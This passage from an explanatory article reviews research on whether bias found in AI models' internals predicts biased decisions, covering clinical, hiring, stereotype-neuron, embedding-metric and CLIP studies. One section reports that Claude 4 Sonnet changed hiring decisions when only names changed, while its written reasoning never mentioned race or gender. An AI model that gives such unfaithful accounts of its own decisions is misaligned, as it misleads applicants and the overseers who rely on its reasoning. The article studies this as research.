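A gap of Δ multiplies the odds of a "yes" by e^Δ. The last column below applies this to a white patient for whom the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability.

| Question | Model | Average Δ | If "yes" is 50% likely for the white patient, for the Black patient it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
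| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 54% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 54% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 62% |
| Give pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 54% |
| Give pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 45% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

The researchers then removed every race or ethnicity feature they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The racial gap stayed the same in three of the five tasks and shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure. Removing race features from five layers at once did not seem to work any better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tasks, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and pushed the model towards "yes" for white patients.

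These models treated Black and white patients differently, but mostly not through the features that an audit had identified. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in a simple task a model may draw on race in one place, while in a real note race is spread across many features and mixed with medical ones. If so, removing race completely could also remove medical information that the model needs. The more immediate danger is that an auditor switches off the race feature, sees the stereotype fade in a toy task, and assumes the problem is gone.

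### Switching off "biased neurons"

Several studies in 2026 tried the same thing with neurons. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* reported the smallest effect. In it, Alex D'Souza compared how strongly neurons in GPT-2 respond to stereotyped and other completions of the same sentence. Some responded hundreds of thousands of times more strongly to the stereotype, though ratios that large probably come from dividing by a number close to zero. Switching off the top neurons one at a time made stereotyped completions 0.01% to 0.03% less likely on average, but made them more likely in 41% to 51% of cases.

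D'Souza then trained a probe to recognise stereotyped sentences from a model's activations, and it was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for a small Llama model. Removing about 400 neurons, or 5%, from the probe's input reduced its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza switched off the most important neurons in the models themselves, the share of cases in which GPT-2 preferred the stereotyped sentence fell only from 55.97% to 55.85%, and Llama's fell from 58.22% to 57.68%. A model with no preference would score 50%.

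The neurons that a probe relies on can evidently differ from those that the model relies on. D'Souza's explanation is that many other neurons carry the same information, and that it can bypass any one layer. In GPT-2, a probe could recognise stereotypes equally well from the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. This also raises the possibility that the probe had mainly learned which words are common in stereotypes, rather than anything about the model's own preferences.

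In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. They collected 1,018 stereotypes, had a language model write ten fill-in-the-blank sentences for each, and traced which neurons contributed most to the stereotyped answer. On average they found only one to three neurons per stereotype. Switching off the neurons for a whole category, such as age or religion, made BERT assign much lower probability to the stereotyped answers.

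Voria and colleagues' own controls cast doubt on their claim that the effect is selective. They measured perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the expected word a lower probability. In one of the four basic versions of BERT, the rise in perplexity was 2.34 for the targeted stereotypes and 2.03 for the controls. The other three versions showed a clearer difference, such as 1.93 against 1.30. The controls were stereotypes from other categories, so the experiment cannot distinguish damage to the model's handling of stereotypes in general from damage to its handling of language in general. Higher perplexity also doesn't necessarily make the model fairer, because if BERT becomes less likely to complete a sentence about laziness with "young people", it may just name another group.

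In a version of BERT not trained specifically for these tasks, the same intervention also reduced accuracy by 0.46 on judging sentiment and by 0.40 on detecting a disrespectful tone. Accuracy did not change in versions trained for the tasks.

Reducing a model's gender stereotypes can also weaken its factual knowledge of gender. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes stereotyped gender, as when a model assumes that a nurse is "she", from factual gender, as when it refers to a sister as "she". Ideally, a model would lose the stereotypes and keep the facts. Veloso and Schütze switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers in Llama-3.1-8B. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, but the probability of the correct answer to factual questions also fell, from 91% to 80%.

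Neutral words like "they" and "person" rose from 3% to 29% of the probability, while both the stereotyped answers and those of the opposite gender became less likely. Neutral words are a reasonable way to refer to a nurse, but they leave out a sister's gender. Veloso and Schütze traced the wider set of connections that Llama uses for each kind of question and found a large overlap. In one test, the connections for stereotypes were enough to answer factual questions as well as the full model did.

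They warn that a benchmark that covers only stereotypes would record this as a success. Likewise, a drop in stereotyped output doesn't prove that someone has found a "bias neuron", because the model may simply use that neuron for gender.

### Race and gender in hiring

The best evidence that an internal concept changes realistic decisions comes from Karvonen and Marks, who began by examining model outputs. Their paired résumés came from 111 real IT workers. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

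When the researchers named Meta as the employer and added text from its careers page, the gap between Black and white candidates in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to reason before answering, but it returned when they told the models to accept only the strongest candidates.

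The gaps reached 12 points and favoured Black candidates and women. Meta's remarks about diversity probably don't explain this, since deleting them made little difference and text from General Motors and Palantir produced bias in the same direction.

Other output tests show that this direction does not always hold. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, yet most of the models offered them lower pay. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of that gap came from differences in wording, such as describing male candidates as "decisive" and female candidates as "empathetic". When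 both versions had the same description, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one prompted to act as a senior expert.

In a Singapore study, *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from résumés but left in languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models favoured résumés with signs that the applicant was a Chinese or Caucasian man. So an auditor who found that a model links women with competence, or with incompetence, would have trouble predicting even which way its decisions would be biased without knowing the country, the question and the rest of the prompt.

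Karvonen and Marks also read the models' reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" for 20 years of experience and strong technical skills. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because of the résumé's outdated format and his government background. Each explanation would look reasonable on its own.

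#### Editing race and gender out

To reduce the bias, they edited the activations of four open models. They did not use the résumés to find the directions for race and gender. Instead, they used invented scenarios from an earlier study, such as decisions about credit. At each layer, the method has four steps:

1. Average the activations for each group, such as inputs with typically Black names and inputs with typically white ones. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
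2. Subtract one from the other, divide each entry by how much that entry normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩).
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The last step edits race and gender together, at every token and in every layer. If one group averages 11 along the race direction and the other averages 13, the edit sets every candidate to 12, so the model can no longer tell them apart along that direction. Setting the value to zero would also make them equal, but zero is far from the values that normally occur in the model. In early trials, using zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

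After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was a college. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. Before the edit, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. After it, they no longer did so, even though the researchers had built the edit's directions from names and other explicit signals.

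This is stronger evidence than steering offers, because the researchers removed a difference that was already in the models rather than adding anything. Removing it eliminated most of the gap in decisions, so the models' own representations of race and gender must have been contributing to those decisions, on inputs that at least resemble real ones.

The edit had side effects, though. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, 1.1 points in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B also accepted 67% of candidates instead of 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But closing a racial gap of 12 points by raising the lower group would increase the average acceptance rate by only 6 points, not 13.5, so the edit probably changed the model's standards as well.

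The researchers found the bias by testing the models' outputs. The edit uses directions for race and gender that they could compute without looking at any hiring decisions. The models treated candidates almost equally in the simple set-up but unequally in the realistic one, and an auditor could not have predicted this difference just from knowing that a race direction existed. Editing the models' internals then fixed the bias far more reliably than adding warnings to the prompt.

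Karvonen and Marks tried to predict the bias from the models' internal features. They took models that looked fair in the simple set-up and estimated how much each SAE feature pushed the decision towards "yes" or "no". Models with more race and gender features among the most influential seemed to show more bias in the realistic set-up. But they had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they worried that they might pick out a pattern that fit by chance. The same approach gave inconsistent results when they used it to predict which of the anti-bias warnings would fail.

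## Do bias scores taken from representations match bias in use?

Researchers can learn what a concept does inside one model by steering or removing it. They can also compare many models to see whether the ones whose representations score worse for bias are also more biased in use. The two measures mostly disagreed in studies of older models. Later studies found close agreement in some settings, which have a few things in common.

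### Scoring the associations between words

The best-known intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017. A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, and many language systems then used these lists as input. WEAT is modeled on a psychological test in which people sort words into categories, and their speed indicates which categories they associate.

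The test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. To study gender and work, X might contain jobs that people associate with men, Y jobs that they associate with women, A male words and B female words. For each job w, the researcher computes how much closer it lies to the male words than to the female ones:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

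where cos is cosine similarity. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, give the final score as

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A positive d means that the embedding matches the stereotype. Here is an example with four words and invented similarities:

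| | he | she |
| --- | --- | --- |
| engineer | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| nurse | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For "engineer", s is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and for "nurse" it is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The difference between these two values is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so d = 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.

That is the highest score possible, but it means little here because, with one job on each side, any difference in the stereotyped direction gives exactly 2, even a difference of 0.006. Real tests use lists of words, so d depends on how cleanly the two lists separate. Even then, d would stay the same if every association in the embedding shrank to a tenth of its size. It measures how consistent a link is, not how large it is, which is one reason to doubt that it tracks the size of a harm.

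Researchers have since extended WEAT to sentences, images and models that represent a word differently in each context. Many also use "intrinsic" for scores computed from the probabilities a model gives to words, for instance by comparing the probability of a sentence about a male engineer with that of the same sentence about a female engineer. Those scores don't require reading any activations, so they are less informative about representation audits than the name implies.

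Intrinsic bias is also different from implicit bias. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) explains that "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe where a bias is, while "implicit" and "explicit" describe how openly the model expresses it. An implicit bias in a model's answers is therefore still extrinsic.

### Scoring what a system does to people

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, illustrate extrinsic measures with a system that filters CVs. Suppose that 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply, and the system passes 80 of the men and 70 of the women. The gap is 10 percentage points. In symbols it is

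P(Ŷ = 1 | G = man, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = woman, Y = 1)

where G is the applicant's gender, Y = 1 means that the applicant is qualified, and Ŷ = 1 means that the system passes the applicant. A fairness standard called equality of opportunity requires this gap to be zero. The harm is easy to state: the system overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men. A WEAT score of 1.2 has no such translation.

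It matters which errors are measured, because a hate speech detector can leave a group exposed by missing abuse aimed at it or silence the group by flagging its harmless posts. Researchers therefore often compare recall (the share of hateful posts that the detector finds) and precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) across groups.

Extrinsic scores can be unstable too. Orgad and Belinkov trained a model to predict people's occupations from their biographies, then measured how the gap in precision between men and women correlated with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, but −0.80 and −0.89 on two versions with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The same model therefore appeared biased in opposite directions depending on the test set's gender balance. When an intrinsic score doesn't match an extrinsic one,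 either score may be unreliable.

### Weak agreement in older models

By 2020, WEAT had become a standard way to show that a method for removing bias worked. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 papers published at major conferences since January of that year that used WEAT or its sentence version. This practice assumes that reducing bias in a model's representations also reduces bias when the model is used. The researchers knew of no work that had confirmed this assumption, so they tested it on hundreds of trained models.

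They trained word embeddings in English and Spanish with two common methods, word2vec and fastText. They then made some versions less biased and others more biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart in the finished embedding. They built a system on each version for one of two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, which includes working out whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence with a nurse, a farmer and the word "she", a biased system is more likely to make a mistake when "she" is the farmer. The second was hate speech detection, for which they labelled 10,000 English tweets by the gender of the target. They computed the correlation between the WEAT score and the gap in the system's performance for every combination.

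Only some of these correlations were positive, though all would have been clearly positive if WEAT worked as people hoped. For coreference, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation with word2vec and none with fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT and the recall gap rose together when they altered finished embeddings, but moved in opposite directions when they altered the training text. In Spanish, where they also tested bias against migrants, they found no positive correlation overall.

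Harm is hard to predict without testing the task itself, because the direction of bias can differ even between embeddings trained on the same kind of Twitter text. Before any alteration, the English detector built on fastText had 10 points more precision on abuse aimed at men than on abuse aimed at women, while the one built on word2vec had 4 points less.

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 larger models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, that represent each word according to its context instead of giving it a fixed embedding. They measured how much each model's scores varied between genders, races or religions on two intrinsic measures, one based on WEAT and the other on word probabilities. They also measured this variation in toxicity detection, hate speech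 detection and text generation.

The correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were both positive and statistically significant. For religion, the probability-based measure correlated negatively with all four extrinsic measures. Correlations for a separate stereotype score ranged from −0.32 to 0.10.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, took seven BERT-type models and made three debiased versions of each, giving 28 models in all. Their intrinsic scores also came from word probabilities, and measured how often a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across nine combinations of measures, τ ranged from −0.20 to 0.53, and two of the nine values were significant. Even at the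 highest τ, the two measures disagreed about the order of roughly one pair in four.

All three debiasing methods improved the intrinsic scores. They also reduced bias in rating how similar two sentences were, but tended to increase it in predicting occupations and in classifying whether one sentence followed from another. A company that relied on the intrinsic scores would have thought all the changes were improvements.

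Hardly anyone now builds a product on word2vec or a small version of BERT, and the models in all three studies were far smaller than today's chatbots. But the reasons for the disagreement still matter, because a score computed from SAE features or probes could fail in the same ways.

### Measuring the same bias twice

A simple explanation is that the researchers were often comparing different biases. One of the WEAT tests that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used measures whether male words lie closer to mathematics and female words closer to the arts. Their coreference test, WinoBias, is about jobs, and an embedding could link women to poetry without linking them to secretarial work.

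Cao and colleagues' WEAT-like measure used pleasant and unpleasant words. Because some of the tasks concerned toxicity, they replaced those words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic ones. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English part of the 2020 study with 45 embeddings at different levels of bias, and took the words for WEAT from the extrinsic test itself. For WinoBias, they used its job titles and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her".

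| Study and extrinsic test | Correlation with standard words | Correlation with matched words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues: toxicity of the model's own text, gender | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| The same, race | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| The same, religion | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Katô and Miyao: coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Katô and Miyao: hate speech detection, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
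| Katô and Miyao: hate speech detection, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The coreference result reverses the earlier finding. Katô and Miyao also tried a second intrinsic measure, based on a small classifier. It improved too, but only to between 0.56 and 0.67.

The correlation might be weaker across models that differ for natural reasons. To produce embeddings with different levels of bias, Katô and Miyao moved the WinoBias words and their close neighbours, then measured WEAT on those same words. Moving "secretary" towards "she" raises the WEAT score and also makes the coreference system more likely to link the two words. Still, this method did not guarantee a high correlation, because the same procedure failed to produce one for hate speech.

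Katô and Miyao suspect that the tasks explain the difference. To resolve "she" in a sentence about a physician and a secretary, a system relies directly on how closely it associates the pronoun with each job, which is what WEAT measures. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on much more than whether it contains a hateful word. If they are right, a representation score predicts bias best in tasks that depend directly on the association it measures. It would predict bias less well in decisions about whom to hire or treat, which are more like detecting hate speech.

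The 0.91 correlation in Cao and colleagues' study should also be read with caution, because it rests on only 12 of the 19 models. The other seven were unsuitable for writing text. Many of the other correlations stayed insignificant after the change of words, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of measure need not correlate even when such mismatches are corrected. In one comparison of racial stereotypes, they also kept only the four groups that both measures covered. The correlation rose from −0.08 to 0.19, which could easily be chance.

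#### The text used for the measurement

Even the same internal measure can give different results on different text. Orgad and Belinkov tested this with models that predict occupations from biographies. Their internal measure was how easily a classifier could extract a person's gender from the model's representations, which is closer to the probes auditors use now than WEAT is.

The measure of how strongly a model represented gender accounted for 57% of the variation between models in one kind of unfairness when the representations came from the biographies (r² = 0.567). With the same models and the same measure of unfairness, it accounted for only 2.5% when the representations came from WinoBias sentences (r² = 0.025). How strongly a model represented gender in sentences about physicians and secretaries was therefore almost useless for predicting how it would treat men and women in biographies.

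This fits Ahsan and Wallace's finding that feature labels stopped being reliable when they moved from ordinary text to hospital notes. An auditor who scores a model on short template sentences such as "This is the Quran" may learn little about how it handles asylum applications from Muslims.

#### Better models can have stronger associations

A score can also rise for a reason unrelated to how a model treats people. Ghate and colleagues ran 26 association tests on 131 versions of CLIP, covering race, gender, age and two harmless subjects. One of the harmless tests measured whether a model places flowers closer to pleasant things and insects closer to unpleasant ones. They compared the scores with the models' results on 35 image tasks.

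More accurate models had clearer associations on the harmless tests, with correlations of 0.56 for flowers and insects and 0.78 for musical instruments and weapons. For gender, the correlation was negative in two of the settings (−0.51 and −0.27). A positive gender score meant that the model placed women closer to pleasant things, as people tend to, so in those settings the more accurate models were more favourable to men.

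In the title of Ghate and colleagues' paper, "correlates with downstream performance" refers to accuracy, not biased behaviour. They did not test whether the models with the worst representation scores treated anyone worse. Their results give an auditor a reason for caution when ranking models, since part of the difference between two scores may reflect how well each model has learned associations of every kind. They also found that the choice of training data affected the scores far more than a model's design did, and that some filtering methods that improve accuracy were associated with higher bias.

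### What training can change in between

Developers of older language systems took a pretrained model and trained it further on examples of a particular task, which is called fine-tuning. If an auditor measured the pretrained model, fine-tuning would then change it.

Kaneko and colleagues saved their models every 500 steps during fine-tuning and tested each copy. Bias in the task rose as training went on, and the debiased models gradually lost their advantage. The researchers attributed this to the fine-tuning data. In the examples used for one task, masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by about 140,000 to 56,000. Jin and colleagues had earlier found that debiasing survived fine-tuning, but Kaneko and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered only one model and two datasets.

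Measuring the models after fine-tuning did not remove the disagreement, however. Only three of the nine τ values improved, and the highest was 0.38. Fine-tuning is therefore one source of the disagreement, but it can't be the only one.

Today most people adapt a model by prompting it, which doesn't change its weights. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier studies of how intrinsic and extrinsic bias are related. Some found a weak relationship after fine-tuning, and others found a stronger one with prompting.

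The strongest results come from *Bias after Prompting* by Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on the WinoBias sentences. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to each possible continuation, then from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was at least 0.94 in every model. On questions about other traits, it was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but the lower limit was only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

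Sivakumar and colleagues give good evidence that developers cannot assume bias in a pretrained model will disappear in use. It is much weaker evidence that scores taken from a model's internals match bias in use, because their "intrinsic" score came from output probabilities. They also used the same measure and the same sentences for both scores, so the two tests were nearly the same.

The correlations are also across occupations within a model, and describe the pattern of bias but not its size. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap between male and female pronouns fell from 22% before prompting to 10% after it, though the model still favored the same pronouns for the same jobs. An auditor could have predicted which jobs would show bias and still have badly overestimated how much.

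Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, a study of training data. They counted how often male and female words appear near 220 occupations in a sample of the text used to train OLMo 7B, an open language model. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. The base model's writing followed these proportions closely. Versions further trained to follow instructions mentioned women more, but kept stereotyped associations between gender and jobs. For a bias like this one, a developer may learn as much from counting words in the training data as from looking inside the model.

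### Comparing a model with its own earlier version

Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, used real internal representations from fairly recent chat models and got the best results so far. Their question was narrower than that of the earlier studies, because they measured how a model's associations had shifted since an earlier version instead of scoring the model in isolation.

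Fine-tuning can distort a model's whole space of activations, so a direct comparison of the two versions may be misleading. To get around this, the researchers described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed "anchor" sentences:

r(x) = [cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a₁₀₀₀))]

Here e(x) is the model's average activation in its final layer for sentence x, and a₁ to a₁₀₀₀ are the anchors. Both versions of the model process the same anchors, so the two descriptions are comparable. For sentences about a particular group, the researchers then computed

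B = average distance to negative sentences − average distance to positive sentences

using sentences such as "This person is unreliable" and "This person is trustworthy". The bias shift is

ΔB = B(new version) − B(old version)

If ΔB is negative, the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

Jeliński and colleagues created models with different amounts of bias by fine-tuning versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma on harmless data and on deliberately harmful data, then blending the two results in various proportions. They compared ΔB with the change in three output tests, under two fine-tuning methods. In 15 of the 18 combinations of model, test and method, ΔB fell significantly as output bias rose. The strongest correlation was −0.84, for Llama on a test of agreement with stereotypes. Gemma, the smallest model, had much weaker correlations, including one of −0.04.

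The new method takes about three minutes per model, while the output tests take from nine minutes to more than two and a half hours. A sentence version of WEAT did worse than the new method on two of the three tests. On one of those two, it ranked a Llama model with increased bias below one without increased bias in about 22% of comparisons, compared with about 4% for the new method.

But the researchers also tried a measure of how far the groups' representations had moved in any direction, favourable or not, and it got only about 14% of the same comparisons wrong. Much of the signal may therefore just be that harmful fine-tuning changes a model a lot.

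Jeliński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained 21 new versions of Llama on mixtures containing different amounts of harmful data. On the stereotype test, the correlation was −0.87, but both ΔB and the model's agreement with stereotypes changed in a single jump between 0% and 10% harmful data. The researchers conclude that ΔB can show that a version has become more biased, but not how much harmful data it was trained on or which groups are affected. They also did not separate bias from a reduced tendency to refuse requests.

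A developer produces many versions of a model before release, and could still run a three-minute check on each one to decide which need a full set of output tests. Nobody has yet shown that the check works on ordinary fine-tuning, where no harmful data is added on purpose.

### Associations and decisions in recent models

Studies of leading commercial models measure associations through prompts because outsiders can't read the models' activations. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found that these prompt-based associations correlated with models' decisions more strongly than embedding-based scores did.

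A more recent study, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), found no such link. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, on Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the upper class in Santiago. The study measured this association by asking each model to divide 100 points between more and less prestigious universities or schools for a person with a given surname. It measured decisions by having each model score 192 invented applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changing between versions.

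Gemini gave upper-class surnames 62 more points for high status than common ones, and Claude gave them 54 more, but both models treated the two kinds of surname almost identically in decisions. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations but the largest effect on decisions in favour of upper-class names, which was still under a tenth of a standard deviation. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

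With eight models, that figure is compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one. The decisions also showed very little bias, so there was little for an association to predict. The more useful finding is that a model can encode what a surname implies without detectably using it in its decisions.

The set-up may have helped, because each applicant came with four clear pieces of evidence and, in the main test, the model had explicit weights for combining them. Abdullah X also ran the test without the weights and still found no reliable advantage for upper-class names. But Karvonen and Marks's models had also looked fair in simple hiring tests, until the prompts included details about a real employer.

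### When a representation score is likely to predict

Together, the studies support using a representation score under fairly strict conditions. The score should cover the same groups and kind of bias as the decision the auditor cares about. The auditor should compute it from the final or near-final model, on the same kind of text the model will process in use. It also seems to help if the task depends directly on the association the score measures, or if the auditor compares two versions of one model.

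These conditions make early auditing much less appealing. An auditor must know what people will use a model for to choose groups and text that match that use. An auditor who knows this and has the final model could often run the output test as well.

None of these studies compared internal scores from a range of current leading models with those models' decisions about the same people. The studies that analyzed representations used word embeddings, older models or chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the surname study didn't analyze representations. Karvonen and Marks's attempt with SAE features was inconclusive. The developers of the largest models could run a better test because they have the activations and dozens of internal versions to compare.

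## Did systems built on CLIP later show what its neurons had shown?

Nobody has run such a test on the leading models, but CLIP allows a rougher check in hindsight. OpenAI's researchers described its sensitive neurons in March 2021. Other people built CLIP into search tools, data filters and image generators, and researchers have since tested many of these systems for bias. Some of the associations from the neuron study appeared again in those tests, but output tests had found the clearest ones at least as early. Several serious later findings don't match any association that anyone had reported in a neuron.

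### OpenAI's tests of CLIP's outputs

The neuron study came out on 4 March 2021 and cites the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues' *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). That paper acknowledges that OpenAI had not filtered the training pictures and captions, and that CLIP had learned many social biases from them. It also reports tests in which CLIP labelled photographs of people. *Evaluating CLIP*, published that August by Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), describes these tests separately. Goh and colleagues thank Agarwal and Krueger in the neuron study, so the researchers studying CLIP's neurons were in touch with those testing its behaviour.

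Testers had CLIP assign one of 21 labels to each of 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces sorted by race, gender and age. Fourteen of the labels combined a race with a gender. The testers added three labels related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

| Race in FairFace | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
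| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave non-human labels to Black people almost twice as often as to any other group. An auditor who had seen the neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas would have expected this, but the testers found it without examining any neurons.

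The crime labels are more surprising, because CLIP gave them most often to white and Indian people. The neuron that links terrorism to the Middle East might have led an auditor to expect that Middle Eastern people would get them most often, though "terrorist" was not one of the labels. Part of the explanation may be that CLIP underuses the label "White". In another of OpenAI's tests, it chose "White" for only 58.3% of the people whom FairFace lists as white, but chose the listed race for 91.3% of everyone else. If the race label scores low for a white face, a crime label can more easily get the highest score.

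The labels also varied by age. About 18% of people under 20 received a crime label, compared with about 12% of those aged 20 to 60. People under 20 also had the highest rate of non-human labels, at 14%. When the testers added the label "child" and reran the test, the share of 10- to 19-year-olds with a crime or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Developers who build products on CLIP choose the labels, so they can cause or prevent much of this harm without changing the model.

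Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs of members of the US Congress. When they counted only labels to which CLIP gave a fairly high probability, the top labels for both men and women were words like "lawmaker". When they included less probable labels, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. These weaker associations would matter in a search engine that shows hundreds of results, but hardly at all in a product that uses only the most probable label.

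The problem with crime labels persists. In a similar test, *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (2025) found that the share of faces CLIP matched to "criminal" ranged from 2.4% to 29.4% across seven groups of FairFace photographs.

### Mixed-race faces

The low figure for the label "White" led to one of the best-known later findings. In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) suspected that CLIP had learned the "one-drop rule", by which Americans have historically assigned people of mixed ancestry to the less advantaged group. They blended photographs of people who identified as Black, Asian or Latino into photographs of white people in steps of 5%. They made 1,000 series for each combination and checked which race label CLIP scored highest at the halfway point.

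CLIP in effect treats white as the default. It matched 69.7% of the Black-white blends of women to "Black", 75.8% of the Latina-white ones to "Latina" and 89.1% of the Asian-white ones to "Asian". For men, the effect was small for Black-white blends (53.8%) and absent for the other two. A face's similarity to "person" also rose and fell with its similarity to "White" (correlations of 0.60 to 0.82) much more closely than with its similarity to any other race label (0.11 to 0.40).

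The version of CLIP that Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan tested had more than a million downloads in the month before they wrote, so their finding may have applied to a lot of software. Goh and colleagues had found that CLIP represents ethnicity mainly through its region neurons, but they reported nothing to suggest a white default. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan mention the terrorism/Islam neuron as an example of known bias, but their own hypothesis came from psychology and from OpenAI's output test.

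### Women, emotion and sex

*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also started from a finding in psychology, that people tend to attribute fewer emotions to a woman they see as a sexual object. The researchers tested whether CLIP has a similar bias, using standardised photographs of ten women looking angry, sad or happy, some taken in a black shirt and some in a bra. With an association test of the same form as WEAT, they measured whether captions that mention the emotion lie closer to the pictures of fully clothed women.

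Seven of the nine models tested showed a significant effect for anger, but most showed none for happiness. The effect also carried over to a program that uses CLIP to write captions. The program used words for the woman's emotion less than half as often when she was partly clothed.

In a second test, the researchers compared ordinary photographs of male and female scientists, doctors and chief executives. They measured whether CLIP placed the women closer than the men to phrases about sex, relative to phrases about the profession. The women were significantly closer in eight of nine models for chief executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists.

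One of the nine was RN50x4, the version of CLIP whose neurons Goh and colleagues mainly studied, so the two methods can be compared on the same model. RN50x4 did not link emotion to clothing in any of the tests, but it did link female doctors and executives to sex, with large effects of 0.88 and 1.13. Goh and colleagues had found a neuron for pornography in this model, but they did not report any connection between it and women's jobs. Finding the neuron could have prompted someone to run the test, but it could not have shown them which professions to try or which way the result would go.

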